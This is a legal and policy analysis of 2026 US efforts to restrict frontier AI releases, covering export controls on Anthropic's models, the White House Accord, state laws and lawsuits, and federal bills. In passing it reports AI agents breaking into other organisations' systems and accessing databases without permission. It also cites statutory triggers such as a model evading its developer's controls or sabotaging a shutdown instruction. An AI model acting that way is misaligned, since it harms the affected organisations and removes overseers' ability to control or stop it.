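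Fable users send prompts and get answers, without seeing the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to call this a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also treated the remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules, and Mayer Brown noted that all three opinions were still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

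The government's best reply is that access can leak technology through distillation. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese companies do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled programmer can slowly reconstruct an approximation of the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model a controlled release.

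Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it "far from clear" that remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein was writing on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and did not know which provisions it cited. The framework is plausible in that the government can control AI technology and can do so by letter, but it is a much less plausible basis for cutting off ordinary customers. A court would decide for itself what the Act covers, and BIS's past opinions would count against the government. The restriction on employees who handled the weights had a firmer basis.

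Anthropic might have had a further defence, because the regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. That exemption fits published weights better than a model that stays on the company's servers, so export controls could be less useful against open models. The essay calls IEEPA, the sanctions statute, "even shakier" than export controls, partly because it exempts informational materials.

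### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls two weeks after imposing them. In a letter of 26 June, he let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He kept the right to change the list at any time and to reconsider the licence requirement if circumstances changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that he did not elaborate on the commitment and that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak.

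Fable 5 remained unavailable until a further letter, dated 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counted 18 days from the first letter to the last. Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 1 July. The only condition on record was a promise to cooperate, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

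Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to the model. Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, that no export classification covered access to a model in the cloud, and that Fable and its answers were informational materials. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. As a result, *Legion Legaltech v. United States* produced no ruling on whether using a model is an export.

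The next order could easily end without a court ruling in the same way. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which brought its models back in less than three weeks. A lawsuit would probably have taken longer, and the company would have been suing the department whose permission it needed. The government can also end a case that is going badly by lifting the controls, as long as the plaintiff is satisfied with getting the model back.

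### OpenAI's delayed launch and the secret framework

OpenAI previewed its next model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos. It had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI described the limited preview as a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

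The government issued no public order this time. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee had already concluded that the government was not just singling out Anthropic.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect bodies such as AISI, which had tested Fable before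 its launch.

The government has good reasons to keep some of the benchmark secret. Published hacking problems would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well on them. But the government could still publish the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests combining classified tests with a public threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers at least know when the government will review a model. Without a public threshold, a developer has to ask the government whether its model needs review.

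### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the six companies that later pledged to hire auditors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", sets out "four layers of controls and audits" for each company to apply to itself. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text.

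The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some at a December meeting with the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan lists them:

| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking into systems | Announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January |
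| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor | Have an outsider assess the controls independently | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, and make sure that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, which dealt only with hacking, but it lets each company decide what level of safety is sufficient. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls that work as designed could get a clean report. None of the four layers requires a company to delay a release after a bad audit. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "police yourselves". The signatories acknowledged that it might make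 sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### Voluntary framework or de facto licensing?

The administration's documents support its claim that the system is voluntary. The order disclaims licensing, the accord is only "morally binding", and OpenAI received a request. Kessler told Congress that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. But when a congressman at the same hearing asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process.

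The Center for American Progress argues that this amounts to licensing, because the administration decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI had just seen the government force Anthropic, a competitor, to shut down its best models, so it could hardly treat a request as optional. The Center accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to a president holding this power in secret and without rules, because he could use it to reward friends or punish critics.

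The critics are right that developers of models with strong hacking abilities no longer have a free choice. The OpenAI case comes closest to prior approval, since OpenAI had a finished model but waited for the government to agree to a full launch. The Anthropic case was more like an emergency stop, because the models were already on sale. But two cases in one month are thin evidence of a settled system. A licensing law would normally require every developer of a covered model to apply, and it would set criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. The current arrangement is formally less strict than licensing, but it is also less predictable because developers in 2026 had none of these protections.

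The threat of export controls may also weaken with time. Lutnick's letter did not prohibit Anthropic from serving Americans, who lost access to Fable only because the company could not separate them from foreign users at short notice. A developer that had already verified its customers' nationality could keep a model on sale in the United States while it disputed the limits on foreign access. The threat would still be serious, because the developer would lose its foreign revenue and perhaps the help of many of its researchers, but the government could no longer count on an export order to stop a domestic release.

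## Using state law and the courts

A state legislature can write a law specifically for AI models, and a state attorney general can ask a judge to restrain a developer under existing laws. California and New York have passed laws that mainly require frontier developers to publish and report information. The attempts to stop new models have instead come through lawsuits under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance.

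### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the training into stages. Most duties fall only on "large frontier developers", defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with billions in investment but few sales would have only the lighter duties.

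SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. A model that could help a poisoner kill ten people, but could not plausibly do worse, would fall outside the definition.

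Each large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews all this before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer chooses its own capability thresholds, and no official has to approve them.

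But the developer must then follow its framework. If it has promised not to release a model above a certain threshold without specific safeguards, releasing one without them breaks the law. SB 53 therefore gives some legal force to policies that were previously voluntary. The main weakness is that a developer can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could loosen a rule, release a model the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change three weeks later.

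Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model. The basic report includes information such as the model's intended uses and supported languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Because the report can be published at the same time as the model, outsiders may have no time to object. Developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the original for five years. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, but a limited preview that lets partners use it does.

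After release, developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights counts only if it results in death or injury, although stolen weights could be dangerous long before anyone is hurt. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without physically harming anyone may not count either, unless it also deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

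Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. The penalty section covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller one that fails to publish its report. The law sets no pass mark and gives no official the power to delay or withdraw a model.

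*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, explains how to put the law into practice and does not grade each company's compliance. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns, as models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed external databases without permission. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports to address first. Contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports, so the study is well informed but not detached. The state has yet to publish its own evidence, as the office's first annual summary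 of incidents is not due until 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act and the stricter drafts

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have been a condition on release, although the developer would have been the first to judge whether its own model met it.

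Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. The compromise used much of that text but kept several of New York's provisions. It also replaced a test based on the cost of computation with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

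Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final law appears not to include the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The law firm Davis Polk describes the final duties as filing disclosures, publishing and following a risk management framework, and reporting safety incidents, none of which prevents a release.

The amended law is still tougher than California's in some respects. When Hochul announced the agreement, she said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and would face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, gets broad powers to make rules and enforce the law. It could use them to demand more detailed evidence, which would address one of the weaknesses in California's law.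 But the department would probably need a new statute before it could make a rule allowing it to reject a model, because the legislature dropped the only provision that made release depend on risk.

California's legislature had already passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Before training a covered model, developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. They would also have had to hire independent auditors every year. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a violation.

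Supporters could point to a clear legal duty that applied before anyone was hurt. But the bill gave no test or number for separating a reasonable risk from an "unreasonable" one, so a cautious developer might have delayed a harmless model, while a confident one could have released a dangerous model and defended its judgement later. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. That is a weak reason to ignore a general model that can help make a weapon, because the model is dangerous whether or not its developer offers it for high-risk work.

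After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The complaint has ten counts, including violation of the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

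On 28 September, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. The order would prohibit OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, as Stan reported in *Stop calling it safe* (2026). It would also restrict the collection of children's data, misleading claims about safety, and design choices that make ChatGPT seem human or keep users talking. The request goes further than most pre-release standards because it applies to development.

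Florida's evidence includes several incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or entered other organisations' systems, among them an Australian health department site. Uthmeier also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behaviour. Walker and Lotz (2026) add in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Florida also relied on OpenAI's own calls for regulation, arguing that the company had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

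To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff must normally show that it is substantially likely to win, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that no other remedy, such as damages, would be adequate, and that the order would serve the public interest. Florida courts often presume irreparable harm when the government sues to enforce a statute, so the argument may centre on whether the state is likely to win.

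Uthmeier's deception claim is the most conventional. The state must show that OpenAI made statements or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and internal records of safety failures could be strong evidence. But this claim supports an order to stop calling ChatGPT safe much better than an order to stop building its successor, because OpenAI could end any deception by describing its products accurately.

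Public nuisance fits the larger request better because it covers unreasonable interference with rights the public shares, such as health and safety, and a court can order the defendant to end that interference. Uthmeier called OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man", as quoted in Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). The state would have to connect past incidents to a catastrophe that a future model might cause. Some courts have also refused to extend nuisance law to products. Oklahoma's Supreme Court did so in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers. That decision does not bind Florida's courts, but OpenAI can use the same reasoning.

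The proposed order is also vague. Florida asks for "third-party approved safety guardrails", which leaves open who the third party would be, which tests it would use and what result would pass. Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe the prohibited acts in reasonable detail. A judge would therefore have to write much of a safety standard, probably with help from each side's experts, or order something that OpenAI could satisfy by finding a sympathetic auditor. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

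### The Public Citizen suit

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The groups want to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. OpenAI has objected that Florida's case singles out one company, an objection the groups avoid by suing several developers at once.

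The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Courts can issue injunctions under this law and order companies to return money, but private plaintiffs cannot get damages. The plaintiffs do not need to find a statute that prohibits building dangerous AI, because a practice can be unfair without being otherwise illegal. In consumer cases, California courts often compare the harm a practice does with its usefulness. A court using this test here would weigh a disputed risk of catastrophe against the benefits of products that more than a billion people use.

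First, the groups must show that they have standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet that test if it spent resources, other than on the lawsuit itself, to counter a practice that threatened its mission. Public Citizen may therefore have standing, but a person who fears a future AI disaster probably would not.

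The developers can argue that the legislature already considered catastrophic risk and chose transparency in SB 53 instead of a ban. California courts do not use the Unfair Competition Law to prohibit conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted. But SB 53 does not specifically permit a developer to release a model because it has reported on it, and the law's duties add to those under other laws. Compliance with SB 53 is therefore unlikely to be a complete defence. A stronger argument is that judges can decline to issue orders that would make the court do a regulator's work, such as supervising research at several companies for years. The case was three weeks old in early December, so the court has had little time to consider these arguments.

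State consumer protection law may have more influence through narrower cases, in which an attorney general treats a broken safety promise as deception, as the FTC does. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell state attorneys general. The White House Accord contains several voluntary commitments.

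### When federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by saying in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. Preemption can also be implied when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves no room for state rules, when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A federal agency's rules can also preempt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency power to make them.

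Whether federal approval of a product blocks state-law claims depends heavily on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's claims over a catheter that had federal premarket approval, because the medical device statute expressly barred states from imposing different or additional requirements. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a claim by a woman who had lost her forearm after an injection of an approved drug. The statute had no similar clause for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without breaking federal law. A federal licence for frontier models would therefore not automatically stop states from adding their own requirements.

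As of December 2026, there is no federal frontier AI statute to displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though several bills in Congress would preempt some state AI laws. The president cannot override a state law by executive order alone. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers still need a legal ground that a judge will accept, and no court appears to have struck down SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

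The federal testing arrangements of 2026 provide no obvious ground for preempting state law. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and a developer can let CAISI test a model and still publish the report that California requires. If federal officials classify some of the results, SB 53 lets the developer leave them out. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule. A state ban on releasing a model that federal officials had cleared would create a more serious conflict, but the clearance would still need a basis in federal law to preempt the ban.

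### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts read this as limiting what states can do even when Congress has not acted. Courts almost always strike down state laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state competitors. They usually uphold laws that treat both equally, unless the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Companies can also use the First Amendment to challenge laws that force them to disclose information.

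The most useful recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs kept in very small spaces, although almost all of its pork came from other states. Producers said the law would in practice force farmers across the country to change their methods. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of their challenge and rejected the idea that such effects make a law almost automatically invalid. The justices disagreed about how judges should weigh economic costs against moral benefits, so the balancing test remains uncertain.

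SB 53 is in a good position under *Ross*. It applies equally to developers inside and outside California, and most of its burden is writing and publishing documents. A state safety test with a pass mark would be more expensive but could also survive, especially for a hosted model. A developer that failed the test could block users in that state and keep serving the rest of the country, just as the pork producers in *Ross* could sell elsewhere. Limiting a release to certain states is much harder with open weights, since anyone who downloads a copy in Nevada can send it to California. A state ban on releasing open weights could therefore work as a national ban, and its local benefits would have to justify a much larger burden.

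Florida's request faces a more serious version of the same difficulty, because OpenAI is based in San Francisco and an order to stop developing models would restrict work done mostly outside Florida. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a case about punitive damages for a repainted car, the Supreme Court said that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct elsewhere. Uthmeier can answer that models built in California reach customers in Florida and may endanger them. That is a good argument for conditions on what OpenAI offers to Floridians, but a weaker one for letting a Florida county court decide whether the company may train its next model.

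## Writing a new federal statute

A new statute could give the government the clear power over releases that it lacked in June 2026, and limit how officials use that power. Congress was considering several bills by the autumn, but none had become law by early December. Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The bills and where they stand

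Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of these bills in September 2025. Its last recorded action was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers could not deploy a covered model without taking part and handing over what the department asked for, which could include the weights. Those that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no score that a model must reach. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn includes a similar evaluation programme.

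In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a long discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its requirements to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports closely follow state law (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In July they turned one part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the most detailed procedure for stopping a model.

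Two narrower bills appeared the same week. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would give the NSA access to models before release. Warner's bill is in committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)*. He later tried to pass a separate bill that would create an AI Safety Board and require access 45 days before release, but a Republican objection blocked it on 29 September. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he would not give up on it.

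A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. Because it would ban a class of systems, it does not need most of what the other bills set up to judge individual models.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz over a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Nobody has introduced the bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action in 2026 but expected its path to be difficult.

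Anthropic has also circulated a confidential draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's reporting. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft, but it is unclear whether any member of Congress plans to introduce it.

### What triggers the power

A drafter has to decide which models the law covers. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as California's. Warner's July bill covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would determine which capabilities qualify. Defining coverage by capability is closer to what makes a model dangerous than counting operations, but a developer may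 have to test its model thoroughly to find out whether it must submit the model for testing.

Computation is easier to count, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department only raise the computation threshold, not lower it. If better methods let someone train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, even the bill's emergency powers would not cover that model. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's own June proposal used a threshold of 10^25.

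The drafter must also decide what officials have to find before they can act. Under the FRONTIER Act, they must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that already exists, even if the harm is not imminent. A model that could already help someone attack a power grid might qualify even if nobody was planning an attack. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

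Anthropic's draft uses the same figures but a shorter list of dangers: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would therefore seem to fall outside the list. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics have accused the company of letting technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. This criticism is partly unfair, because the figure of 50 describes the size of the risk, and the government could act before anyone dies. But a model likely to kill 40 people would not meet the threshold, however strong the evidence.

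The AI Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold for harm, at ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and some of its triggers require no harm, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. But the incident must happen outside structured testing, so an alarming test result could not trigger an order. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If a court took those words to mean the particular model, the bill would not cover a new model until it had a year of sales.

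The FRONTIER Act can also restrict development and internal use, which release rules usually don't cover. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report involve no harm, but the government can use its emergency power only in response to large events.

### Who decides, and who has to prove it

Under Warner's July bill, the NSA tests the model and shares guidance that the developer may ignore, so no one rules on whether the model can be released. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime.

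The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Commerce Secretary, who must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. A final order needs a written finding that states the facts behind it. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them first. If the developer asks for a hearing, the department must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase.

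Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government can issue the order itself and defend it afterwards. Prior approval shifts the burden of persuasion to the developer, which must produce enough evidence to win approval. This difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because the model then goes on sale if the government has the burden and stays off the market if the developer has it.

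Both drafts rely on outside evaluators for much of the evidence. The FRONTIER Act requires them only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These evaluators must hold a federal licence, report at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. They judge whether a developer's precautions make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very loose, because two competent evaluators could easily disagree about the benefits of a model that nobody has used yet.

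Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Bot Mutiny reports that TechCrunch questioned how this would keep money from influencing the evaluation. The worry is reasonable, because an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even when its fee is fixed. The FRONTIER Act deals with this a little better, because an evaluator can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

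### Deadlines, silence and appeals

A deadline for a review works only if the statute also specifies what happens when officials miss it.

| Bill | When officials can act | If they do nothing | How a developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's July bill | NSA gets access at least 21 days before release | The release goes ahead | It can contest having to register the model; there is no ban to appeal |
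| FRONTIER Act | Provisional order at any time, for up to 45 days; final order for 90 days, renewable | The order lapses | Hearing and decision within 30 days of applying; then a federal court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After an incident, with no fixed end to the order | An unanswered petition counts as refused after five days | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| Anthropic's draft | After a judge agrees | The release goes ahead | It can argue its case before the judge |

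Under the FRONTIER Act, courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional claims. Commerce could therefore hold back a model for 45 days, let the order lapse, and never have to defend its evidence before a judge. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days, less than half that time. A drafter could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week while it stays in force.

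Penalties also vary widely. Warner's bill sets a minimum penalty of $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million a year, for failing to give the NSA access. A company with billions in revenue might prefer to pay, though the Attorney General could ask for more. Under the FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

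### Displacing state law and other federal powers

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Those subjects make up most of California's and New York's frontier laws. The bill would probably block laws already in force too, because it also bars states from enforcing such laws, though a state might argue that an existing law is not "new". States could still use general laws that do not target AI developers, so lawsuits like Florida's would still be possible.

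The June draft would have displaced state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has no such limit. A coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators to set a federal minimum and let states add to it. Developers have a fair interest in filing one incident report instead of several. But a single reporting form could serve that interest without preventing states from regulating risks that Congress has overlooked.

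Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would also displace other federal powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer could sue over any other attempt. This would stop Commerce from repeating the June export order on grounds of catastrophic risk, but Commerce could again cite foreign military intelligence users, as the June letter did. The clause applies where catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason, so a judge would have to determine why the government acted.

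Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. This is probably right, because the draft combines a high threshold with a ban on using other powers. The legal basis for those powers is doubtful, but their use in June got two models withdrawn within hours.

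### One contested model under three bills

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue plans to launch a hosted model on 1 March 2027. In late January, outside evaluators test the model with its safeguards off, and it takes over a simulated power-grid control network in three of ten attempts. The developer repeats the test with the safeguards on, and the model does not take over the network in any of ten attempts. The developer adds that a real grid has alarms that the simulation lacked.

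If Warner's July bill were in force, the NSA would get the model by 8 February. The agency might confirm the evaluators' result and recommend stronger safeguards, but no official could use the bill to stop the developer from launching on 1 March. Commerce could still try an export order, which would raise the same legal doubts as the one in June.

If the evaluators concluded that the risk was catastrophic and imminent, the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order the same day, without warning the developer if there seemed to be no time. The order would require only a "preliminary determination", but the Secretary would have to connect the simulated attack to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A long regional blackout could plausibly cause either.

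If the order came on 1 February and the developer asked for a hearing the next day, Commerce would have until 4 March to decide. The developer would miss its launch date even if it won, unless Commerce decided early. If it lost, it could sue once Commerce issued a final order. The court could set that order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, so the government would probably win an honest disagreement over test conditions.

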